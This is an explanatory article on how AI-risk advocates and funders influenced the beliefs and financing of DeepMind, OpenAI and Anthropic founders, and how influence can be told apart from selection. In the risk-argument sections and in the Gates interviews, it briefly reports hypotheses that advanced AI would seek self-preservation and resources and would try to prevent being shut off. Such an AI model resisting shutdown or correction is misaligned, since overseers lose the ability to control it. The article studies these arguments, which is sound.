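# How advocacy organisations influence AI company founders' safety views and funding

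## What influence on AI founders means and how it can be shown

Since about 2000, a small number of institutes, campaign groups and donors have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. They have taken this argument to the people who found, run and finance AI companies through books, conferences, friendships, grants, investments and, more recently, protests outside company offices. Several founders came to share the worry, and some of them built the companies that now lead the field. Much of the disagreement about this history is over whether the advocates changed what these founders believed and did, or mostly found people who already agreed with them.

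### The risk argument and two movements

AI safety means work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and here chiefly large-scale harm from advanced systems. The central argument is that AI systems will probably, at some point, be able to do most of what people can do. Systems more capable than people across the board could pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and people could then lose control of them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, makes roughly this argument and says it could happen even though few people want it, because decision-makers might miss the danger, or some might see it and fail to coordinate. Two older ideas, both dated in the *Timeline of AI safety*, help explain how this could happen. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any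 sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives such as self-preservation and the acquisition of resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People who accept the argument disagree about how likely the harm is and how to prevent it.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers far away. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to start GiveWell, which rates charities by their results. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The movement,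 which has no leader, later took up AI as part of global catastrophic risk, now a main cause alongside global poverty and factory farming. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI.

The rationalist community is the network that grew around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. From 2006 he wrote long series of posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI for the group blog *Overcoming Bias*, and these posts led to the forum LessWrong. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily in membership, and both like to argue in explicit probabilities. Effective altruists started with global poverty and took up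 AI later, whereas Yudkowsky already had an AI institute when he began blogging about reasoning.

### The organisations

Seven organisations recur. Some do research, some campaign, one mainly gives money away, and several do more than one of these.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky and his co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins wanted to speed up smarter-than-human AI; he reversed course within about three years, and the institute now calls for a halt to AI development.
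- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, studied existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. It closed in April 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its researchers, names entrepreneurs among the groups that the institute tried to reach.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates from 2014. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists five founders, among them the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It lobbies governments, funds research and convenes conferences.
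- Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, makes grants mainly from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and the couple's foundation and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).
- The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit dating from 2022, does research and advocacy, and organised a one-sentence public statement on extinction risk in 2023.
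- METR measures what AI agents can do without human help. It started inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and METR announced its independence in December 2023.
- PauseAI, a protest group that Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international pause in the development of the most powerful systems.

Several of these organisations are linked by money and people. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, by Sandberg's figures, and EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's giving to MIRI at over $14.7 million by July 2022. Tallinn helped to found FLI and was a main funder of the field in its early years. So when two of these organisations credit the same contact with the same effect, their accounts may not be independent evidence. METR is more independent of the companies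 because it takes no money from them or from employees of frontier labs (companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level), though it uses free access to their models.

Most of the history concerns three frontier labs. In the table, "safety-linked" money comes from people or organisations that had already voiced concern about AI risk or funded work on it. The label does not indicate why they provided the money.

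| Company | Founded | Founders | First safety-linked money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Early investment from Peter Thiel's fund and Jaan Tallinn, about 2011 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Musk's backing, from 2015; a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy followed in 2017 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI employees | First investment round, led by Tallinn, 2021 |

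### Belief, conduct and money

Advocates can influence a founder's beliefs, a company's conduct, and where money goes. The relevant beliefs are whether AI could escape human control, and how soon. Conduct includes the decision to start a company at all, what it publishes, how it tests its models, and when it holds one back. The money includes grants and investments that go into a company, and gifts and political donations that later come out of it.

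Evidence about one of these is poor evidence about the others. Anthropic's founders share much of MIRI's argument about AI risk, yet MIRI wants development to stop and Anthropic develops frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described this split on the day in November 2026 when Anthropic's shares began trading. The company had warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones.

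Advocates can also have a great deal of influence on a founder and get a result they did not want. Persuading an ambitious engineer that AI will be the most powerful technology in history gives him a reason to be cautious, but also a reason to build it first. Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against a threat he had spoken about publicly, and it became another company at the frontier of AI.

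Money is usually the easiest of the three to trace, since grants and share purchases leave dated records, but the motive behind it is harder to establish. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader later convicted of fraud, championed effective altruism and was an early investor in Anthropic. He could have invested to make AI safer or to earn a good return.

### The problem of selection

A contact influenced a founder if something would have gone differently without it. This is called counterfactual influence. The main alternative explanation is selection, in which people join a network or take its money because they already share its views.

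The statisticians Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* why influence between friends is hard to distinguish from the tendency of similar people to become friends. In their example, a parent asks Ian whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might say yes because Joey's example inspires him. He might also say yes because the boys became friends through a shared love of roller-coasters, and the same thrill-seeking would lead either of them to jump. Or both might be on a bridge that is collapsing. Restraining Joey helps keep Ian from jumping only if Joey has some effect on Ian.

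The formal version has three links. *X* stands for a person's hidden, lasting traits and *Y* for what the person does. Joey's past *Y* gives information about Joey's *X*. Because friends tend to be alike, Joey's *X* gives information about Ian's *X*, which helps to determine Ian's later *Y*. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no effect on him. In the case of AI, Joey is an advocate, Ian is a founder, and *X* is a readiness to take remote technological dangers seriously. If the advocate says something and the founder later says the same, the sequence alone is not enough to show whether one caused the other. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, is the counterpart of the collapsing bridge. It set off a much wider discussion of extinction risk, both among people who had met the advocates and among people who had not.

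Collecting more of the usual data does not solve this problem while the relevant trait stays hidden. Knowing who follows whom does not solve it either. A founder may resemble a writer he follows without having been influenced by him, even if the writer has never heard of the founder. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and one-sided ties still produced lopsided correlations that looked like influence. Their paper also describes the opposite error. Where ideas do spread between similar people, a personal trait can look like the cause of a choice that the person in fact copied, so the claim that a founder would have reached a view anyway also needs evidence.

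Selection is common in this history, meaning that people often held their views on AI before they joined AI companies. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes effective altruists who went to work at AI companies because they already believed in both AI's promise and its danger. Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010, as a graduate student, according to *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek article on madata.gr that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The pledge was about global poverty in those years, so his signing it is evidence of a disposition to give but little evidence of what he then thought of AI.

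Connections between people, however many, cannot show on their own that one person influenced another. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* inferred a coordinated campaign in 2026 partly from past jobs, political donations and accounts on an effective altruist forum. These facts establish that people knew each other or moved in the same circles, which people who already agree tend to do anyway.

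### Four tests

Four tests help to sort the cases. None is enough by itself.

Contact with an organisation must come before the change it is said to have caused. Timing is the easiest thing to check, so it comes first, and it immediately rules out some claims. Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011, but Sandberg notes that DeepMind was newly founded at the time, so the conference cannot explain why he started the company. It might still have affected what he did next. Timing is harder to establish for books and blogs than for meetings, because there is seldom a record of when someone absorbed an idea.

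Testimony is most useful when the person influenced says that the contact mattered. Advocates' claims about their own effect deserve less weight. Coefficient Giving (2025), for example, wrote that it had "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety in an announcement that also invited new donors to get in touch. Bystanders' claims are no more reliable. A geneticist at an effective altruism conference told AFP that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI risk very seriously today, but the jurist Richard Posner discussed the danger at some length in a 2004 book, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. A founder's silence is also hard to interpret. Amodei, whom AFP calls a key figure in effective altruism's early days, now keeps his distance from the movement. The Trump administration has been attacking it, which gives founders a reason to play down any influence it had on them.

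A third test is whether the founder afterwards gave up money, time, control or a product launch. Such a sacrifice is good evidence that a belief is sincere, but not of where it came from. Signing an open letter requires almost no sacrifice, whereas Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI to start the company. Former employees told Nolan that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were careless about safety and could not be trusted with the technology; some added that Amodei and Altman did not get on. The founders' sacrifice did not last, since Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

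The last of the four, comparison, is the only one that directly addresses selection. It requires that a comparable founder or firm without the contact acted differently. Shalizi and Thomas describe a related method, in which a researcher looks for a second acquaintance who resembles the person just as closely but could not have influenced him. The person's resemblance to the second acquaintance measures selection, and any additional resemblance to the first is presumably due to influence.

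In a hypothetical case, Ruth and Owen take the same university course and both come away worried about runaway software. In 2012 Ruth looks for people who share the worry and joins a reading group on AI risk. Three years later she founds a company, gives an outside panel the power to block its launches, and tells a reporter that the reading group changed her life. The timing and her testimony both support the claim that the group influenced her decision to set up the panel. Owen, who has never heard of the group, founds a company in the same year and gives an outside panel the same power. The claim fails when the two founders are compared, because the worry they shared before 2012 is enough to explain both panels. If Owen had launched without a panel, the evidence for the group's influence would be stronger, though two founders can always differ by chance.

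Hidden personal traits can make an organisation's influence on founders look larger than it is. *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2012) shows that researchers can sometimes prove a minimum amount of influence even when those traits are hidden, but the method is statistical, and the founders of three frontier labs are too few for it. Imitation between companies has the opposite effect, hiding influence that exists. METR worked out an early approach to tying a company's safeguards to the measured abilities of its models, and many AI developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. If a company with no contact with METR copied such a policy from a competitor, the two would behave the same, and a comparison between them would miss METR's influence on both.

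## How the early risk argument reached DeepMind's founders and first investors

DeepMind is the oldest of the three frontier labs, and two of its founders encountered the risk argument before they started the company. Shane Legg heard Yudkowsky give a talk, and Demis Hassabis heard Legg lecture. Legg and Hassabis then met the investor Peter Thiel at a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Separately, Jaan Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays, invested in DeepMind, and funded institutes that were warning about the technology DeepMind hoped to build.

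### Legg and Hassabis

Legg heard Yudkowsky speak in the early 2000s, near the start of his own career in AI. Yudkowsky turned against speeding up AI during those years, so Legg may have absorbed his enthusiasm for the technology before his warnings about it. Another writer, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, shaped Legg's view of how soon the technology would arrive. Legg has said he formed that view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. By 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg certainly saw AI as a danger too. In an interview on LessWrong that year, he ranked it first among the dangers of this century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

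In 2009 Legg gave a lecture on AI safety in London, where he and Hassabis both held research posts at University College London. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 biography of Hassabis, that the two men met there.

Hassabis had wanted to build AI for well over a decade by the time of Legg's lecture. Mallaby described Hassabis's early life at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. At about sixteen, Hassabis wrote the software for Theme Park, a computer game that sold more than five million copies. His employer then offered him a cheque worth over a million dollars in today's money to skip university, but he turned it down and went to Cambridge, determined to build AI. His first company, Elixir, tried to put early AI into computer games.

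The lecture could still have given Hassabis a partner and a reason to take the danger seriously, though two researchers at one university who both wanted to build general AI might well have found each other anyway. A *Book review* of Mallaby on LessWrong says Hassabis sees himself both as a pure scientist who wants to surpass Newton and Einstein and as Ender Wiggin, the hero of a science fiction novel, who plays the pivotal part in an encounter between two groups of intelligences. The scientist would have wanted to build AI even if nobody had ever called it dangerous, but the risk argument appeals more to someone who hopes to be Ender, because it makes the arrival of AI a turning point that one person's judgement could decide.

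Legg went on to use the argument on others. He told TIME that in job interviews he often talked about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive and what risks it might bring, to see how applicants reacted. AGI means an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. Lila Ibrahim, now DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with Legg made her worry about her children's future, but she joined the company anyway. DeepMind's staff are a poor sample of the people who heard the argument, because they don't include applicants it frightened away.

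### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summit

Yudkowsky's institute ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on smarter-than-human AI, with financial help from Thiel. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the August 2010 summit in San Francisco. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis knew that Thiel had been a strong chess player, so he opened with a remark about the balance between the bishop and the knight and did not mention his company. Thiel found him interesting and invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis pitched DeepMind and secured about $2 million for half of the company.

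Yudkowsky does not appear in that version, but Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman, that he introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Altman had made a similar claim in public in 2023, when he credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously. Altman had no part in the deal, however, so his claim adds little evidence.

Both versions could be true. An introduction may have got Hassabis a minute of Thiel's time, and the chess remark may have got him the invitation. But the versions credit different people. Hassabis has told the chess story in interviews for years. Mallaby spoke with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, and a founder is likely to remember what he said himself better than a go-between's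 help. In both versions, Hassabis and Thiel met at an event that existed because of Yudkowsky's institute.

The summit may have mattered a great deal to DeepMind. Mallaby told his audience that Hassabis had "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI start-up whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. If Mallaby is right, the summit did more to get DeepMind started than the risk argument did to shape its founders' beliefs. His claim is probably a little too strong, since it depends on which investors Hassabis knew about, and Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company within four years. Without the summit, DeepMind might have started later or smaller.

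Thiel had funded Yudkowsky's work for years and knew the warning well, but there is little sign that it shaped the investment in DeepMind. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, gives much of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, Thiel's partner at the venture firm Founders Fund. Nosek championed DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end, and he flew to London for its board meetings. Thiel encouraged his partners to back unlikely bets on instinct. Other partners cared more about the lack of a product, and Mallaby agreed at the book launch that the firm eventually stopped investing. All of this is ordinary venture capital reasoning, in which a remote chance of an enormous return justifies a small stake.

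Fifteen years later Thiel was openly hostile to Yudkowsky's warning about companies like DeepMind, although he had funded both Yudkowsky and DeepMind. In a September 2025 lecture, which Gizmodo reported from recordings, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky.

### Jaan Tallinn

The evidence of influence is much stronger for Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had made his money at Skype. He has said repeatedly that Yudkowsky's writing, which he came across in 2009, convinced him that advanced AI could end badly for humanity. He then sought out Yudkowsky in person, became a donor to his institute and, before co-founding FLI, helped to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The account of his change of mind is his own, the order of events fits it, and he has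 since spent a good deal of money and time on the problem. Nothing in his earlier career pointed that way, although he presumably had some interest in the subject already, since he was reading long essays about superintelligence for pleasure.

Tallinn also invested in DeepMind and joined its board. He has described such investments as a way to stay close to the people building the technology and to argue for caution from inside, and he later took the same approach with Anthropic. The drawback is that the money also funds the work he worries about. How much harm or good his stake did depends on whether DeepMind would have found the money elsewhere. Founders Fund had already invested, so Tallinn's money probably affected who had influence over the company more than whether it existed. But a director who is worried about AI still has only one vote, and his presence may reassure recruits and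 later investors who share the worry, which would speed the company up.

### Why one argument led to opposite conclusions

Yudkowsky concluded that people should not build superhuman AI until they knew how to control it, while Hassabis and Legg concluded that they should build it themselves, carefully. Both sides agreed that it was possible and would be extraordinarily powerful, and that a careless builder could cause a catastrophe, but they disagreed on points that the argument does not settle.

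A rough calculation shows when a founder who cares only about avoiding catastrophe should build the system. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if a careful founder builds it, *R* the chance if a less careful rival builds it, and *p* the chance that a rival will build it if the founder stays out. Staying out leaves a risk of *p* × *R*, while building leaves a risk of *r*, assuming the founder gets there first. The founder should therefore build when *r* is smaller than *p* × *R*.

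Suppose the risk is 10 per cent if the founder builds the system (*r*) and 30 per cent if a rival does (*R*). If a rival is certain to build it, the founder cuts the risk from 30 per cent to 10 by building it first. If the chance of a rival building it is only one in five, staying out leaves a risk of 6 per cent, and building raises it to 10. A founder who thinks AI is coming anyway will therefore read a warning about it as a reason to start work, while one who thinks it can wait will stop.

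Yudkowsky's later position differs on another of the three numbers. He thinks nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe, so *r* is almost as high as *R* and both are close to certainty. On this view, a founder gains almost nothing by being careful, and the only useful option left is to lower *p* by stopping everyone. Hassabis believes that a careful team with enough time can do much better than a careless one. He also expected great benefits, which the calculation leaves out, and anyone who expects such benefits will accept some risk to get them. In an interview at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jonathan Levin recalled that DeepMind's original plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

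The weak point in the founders' case, at least in 2010, is *p*. If Mallaby is right that almost nobody would fund an AI company then, no rival was close. The founders could answer that someone was bound to try over several decades. That is plausible, but it supports being ready and does not obviously favour starting at once.

The calculation also assumes that the founder's choice affects no one else, but a promising company attracts competitors. If the resulting race makes everyone hurry, *r* rises, and once it passes 30 per cent in the example, the founder should have stayed out even if a rival was certain. According to Mallaby, Hassabis wanted a single leading project and hoped to keep potential rivals inside it, but this did not happen. At Stanford in 2026, he expressed worry about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and called for "smart regulation", according to the Stanford Graduate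 School of Business.

Hassabis sometimes compares his company to the Manhattan Project. He told Mallaby with pleasure that DeepMind's first office stood by the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard reasoned much as DeepMind's founders did. He feared the bomb, but in 1939 he urged the American government to work on it because Germany might build one first.

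### What DeepMind asked of Google

Google bought DeepMind at the start of 2014 for £400 million, then about $658 million. The founders asked Google to agree to two unusual terms. It would set up an ethics board to oversee the technology, and it would not use DeepMind's work for military purposes. Founders who cared only about the price would have had no reason to ask for these terms, so the request is good evidence that their concern about AI risk was sincere.

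The evidence that safety decided who bought DeepMind is weaker, because Hassabis's reported reasons for passing over two other possible buyers were about commitment and computing power. In Mallaby's account at the Council on Foreign Relations, Hassabis went to dinner with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg mainly to put pressure on Google. Zuckerberg was thrilled by AI, but he was just as thrilled when Hassabis tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3-D printing, so Hassabis concluded that he was not serious. Elon Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, after Hassabis had alarmed him about AI in a conversation. Hassabis turned him down because he did not have enough computers.

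The ethics board achieved very little. In 2015 DeepMind arranged a private meeting of philosophers and technologists at Musk's headquarters in Hawthorne, California, to help fulfil Google's promise of oversight. Mallaby writes that Hassabis let Musk convene it partly to secure the cooperation of a possible rival, but that Musk went on to help found OpenAI. Google never published a list of the board's members.

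The founders then sought a stronger safeguard, negotiating with Google over several years for a structure that would give DeepMind more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that the founders had wanted a legal structure like those of non-profit groups because they believed no single company should control such powerful AI. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The military term seems to have lasted longer than the board, but in February 2025 Google revised its published AI principles to remove a pledge not to build weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

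Hassabis now defends the outcome. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he told Mallaby. He argued that a board would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis, and that rules written years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He also found that the negotiations themselves did damage, because DeepMind was asking for an arrangement that would work even if neither side trusted the other, which implied that he did not trust Google. So he decided to work more closely with Google and earn enough trust to have a say when a safety question came up. He described this change as growing up from an idealist into a realist.

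Hassabis's argument is partly persuasive. OpenAI's non-profit board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. But Hassabis reached his view after losing the negotiation, and it suits both him and his employer. He also passes over the fact that personal trust lasts only as long as the people involved stay in their jobs. If Google's leaders left, or replaced Hassabis, nothing he negotiated in 2014 would obviously bind the successors.

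### Which arguments persuade technical people

The DeepMind case involves only a few people who heard the risk argument, and all of them were unusual. Two projects from 2022 presented the argument to larger groups of machine learning researchers, chosen without regard to their views on risk.

In February and March of that year Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. Gates drew 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and added five on recommendation, according to the project's site, *Interviews*. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* reports that the video conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes and that the researchers were paid. Gates put two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, which is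 dangerous, and that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off.

Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Thirty of those who accepted it had never heard of AI alignment, the research field that works on the problem, and prior familiarity with the field made only a modest difference. Sceptics tended to say that ordinary development and testing would catch such faults, or that designers would not specify goals so badly. Researchers who accepted either argument were more likely to expect human-level AI ever to arrive.

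Five or six months after the interview, 51 per cent said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for a single conversation with a stranger, but the researchers reported the effects themselves, and there was no comparison group that had talked to Gates about something else. The sample may also have been unusually receptive. The invitations did not mention AI safety, but Gates wrote that the very low response rate tilted the group towards friendly people. Gates also skipped some questions when a researcher seemed unconvinced or annoyed.

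In the second project, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns gave about 28 randomly chosen conference authors eight texts introducing AI safety. Everyone read them in the same order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table ranks the texts by the three ratings combined.

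| Rank | Author and piece | Kind of piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | Blog posts on how AI systems change as they grow |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | Talk on the interviews above |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Appeal to researchers who work on language |
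| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Replies to common objections |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Short essay |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | Talk surveying the research |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Explanatory essay |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | Talk giving a philosophical argument |

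The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. They complained about philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Gates and Burns noted that effective altruists tend to like the three lowest-ranked pieces.

With so few readers, only the wide gaps in the table mean much. On how much people liked the piece, Steinhardt's mean score was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A reader of the study calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29 per cent of the time. The exact figure is unreliable because his test assumed that different people scored each piece, when the same people scored both, but the gap is still too uncertain to support any conclusion about the order of the top two.

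A more serious problem is that researchers can like a text without changing their minds. Steinhardt's posts barely mention extinction, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that the danger is real, so researchers may have given high marks to the pieces with the most modest claims. Gates and Burns did not measure how much each piece changed readers' estimates of the risk. They also left the authors' names on the pieces, and readers may be more receptive to a well-known machine learning researcher than to a philosopher making the same argument.

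Founders differ from these researchers in how they come to the argument and how they can act on it. Yudkowsky's long, speculative essays won over Tallinn, although they resemble the writing that the researchers liked least. Tallinn chose to read them, and Hassabis and Legg chose to travel to a conference on superhuman machines when most of their profession found the subject faintly embarrassing. Gates's researchers were answering an email from a stranger. Most were at universities, with a median age of about 30, and many were still doctoral students. A student who comes to accept the argument can change a thesis topic, while a founder or rich investor can start or fund a company. Founders are also unusually confident that they can do things better than others, so a founder who hears that AI will be dangerous in the wrong hands is likely to believe that he can be trusted with it.

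## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference, Musk's donation and the founding of OpenAI

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a closed conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Ten days after it ended, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research, and in December he and Sam Altman launched OpenAI. The conference led to the gift, but its role in OpenAI's founding is less clear, because both men were already worried about AI and were also thinking about Google.

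### What Musk and Altman had already heard

Musk's worry about AI goes back at least to 2012, when he talked to Hassabis about colonising Mars. Musk thought a colony would give people somewhere to go if AI turned against them on Earth, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them. Musk then bought a small stake in DeepMind. He later said he did this to keep an eye on the technology rather than to earn a return. So Musk's alarm came from a company founder rather than a campaigner, though Hassabis had heard the risk argument from Legg.

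In *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, Bostrom argued that the first system to become much more capable than people might pull so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Such a system would probably have the drive for self-preservation that Omohundro had described, so builders who got its goal slightly wrong might be unable to correct it. He also considered the case where the first system obeyed its owners, who could then gain lasting power over everyone else. Readers could come away afraid of AI itself or of whoever owned it first, and Google had just bought the company that looked most likely to build such a system first.

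Musk recommended the book on Twitter about a month after it appeared, and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had already been worried about AI for two years, but the book probably gave him a fuller argument, from an Oxford philosopher he could cite without embarrassment. He was also joining the advocates' circle. CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had helped to start, was describing him as one of its advisers by the time of his gift to FLI.

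Altman was then running Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book. A second post, in March, called for governments to regulate the technology. He ended it by thanking the people who had read drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI; Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy; and Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher at the Chinese company Baidu. Advocates had therefore discussed Altman's argument with him before he published it, but how much they changed it is unknown, and he may have sent them the drafts because he already agreed with them.

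### The conference and its letter

The conference ran from 2 to 5 January. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015), FLI's own bulletin, describes the conference's aim as identifying research that could bring out the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Tallinn paid for it. FLI invited fewer than a hundred people, kept journalists out and asked participants not to attribute what they heard. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk, all three founders of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, attended, but Altman did not. The Future of Humanity Institute, which sent much of its staff, reported that lawyers and economists also came. Bostrom spoke on research into the safety of superintelligence, and his colleague Mike Osborne on how automation would affect jobs.

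Shortly afterwards FLI published an open letter on research priorities, with a longer document attached. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wrote the first drafts with Max Tegmark of FLI and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down, and the attached document listed the control of very advanced systems alongside nearer-term problems such as unemployment and legal liability.

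The letter's mild wording helped it spread. More than 5,000 people soon signed it, including researchers at DeepMind and Facebook. But academics rarely object to a call for more research in their own subject, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer accepted Bostrom's argument. The letter mainly let respected researchers say together, in public, that AI safety was worth working on.

When FLI announced Musk's $10 million donation on 15 January, he gave the researchers' views as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), adding that he agreed and was therefore committing the money. The statement comes from FLI's publicity, and Musk had already been describing the danger for months, so he did not need the researchers to persuade him of it.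 Still, the conference almost certainly affected what he did about it. His earlier AI money had gone into companies. In Puerto Rico he met scientists who wanted to do safety research and an institute ready to pay them, and without these it is hard to see who would have received $10 million for safety research that January.

### Where the money went

FLI opened applications on 22 January and planned to give out about $6 million in a first round. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied. In July FLI announced 37 grants worth about $7 million, so roughly one applicant in eight succeeded. Open Philanthropy provided $1,186,000 of that money, about a sixth, although Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, treated the whole sum as part of Musk's gift.

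Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start. Howie Lempel, its officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Amodei, one of its technical advisers. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded, and around May the organisation told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. It wanted the extra research, but it was equally concerned that good researchers who applied and lost might never come back to the subject, because this was the first set of grants aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

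Musk's terms created another problem because FLI had to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, while applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support. Shorter projects left some of the later money idle. If FLI had chosen only one-year projects, it could have spent $2 million in the first year and nothing in the next two. Open Philanthropy gave its grant without this restriction and also persuaded some applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

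Open Philanthropy thought FLI would very probably have rejected the extra proposals without its grant, but that some of the projects would have found funding elsewhere. Although it was pleased with the grant, it listed many reservations: the research might prove useless, the attention might bring bad regulation, and FLI had only volunteers. As both a partner and a fundraiser, FLI also had a reason to present the applications favourably, and its early estimate had led Open Philanthropy to expect significantly more very strong proposals than it found. FLI's staff reviewed the write-up before publication, which makes these criticisms more believable.

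The 37 projects included work by Russell, Paul Christiano and Owain Evans on how a machine could learn what people value, and by Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University on systems that explain their decisions. Other grants covered autonomous weapons, economic effects and who should pay when a robot causes an accident. MIRI received money for a project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and another grant set up a policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge. Some of Musk's gift thus went to the same circle that had spent years warning about the risks of advanced AI.

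### The standing of safety research

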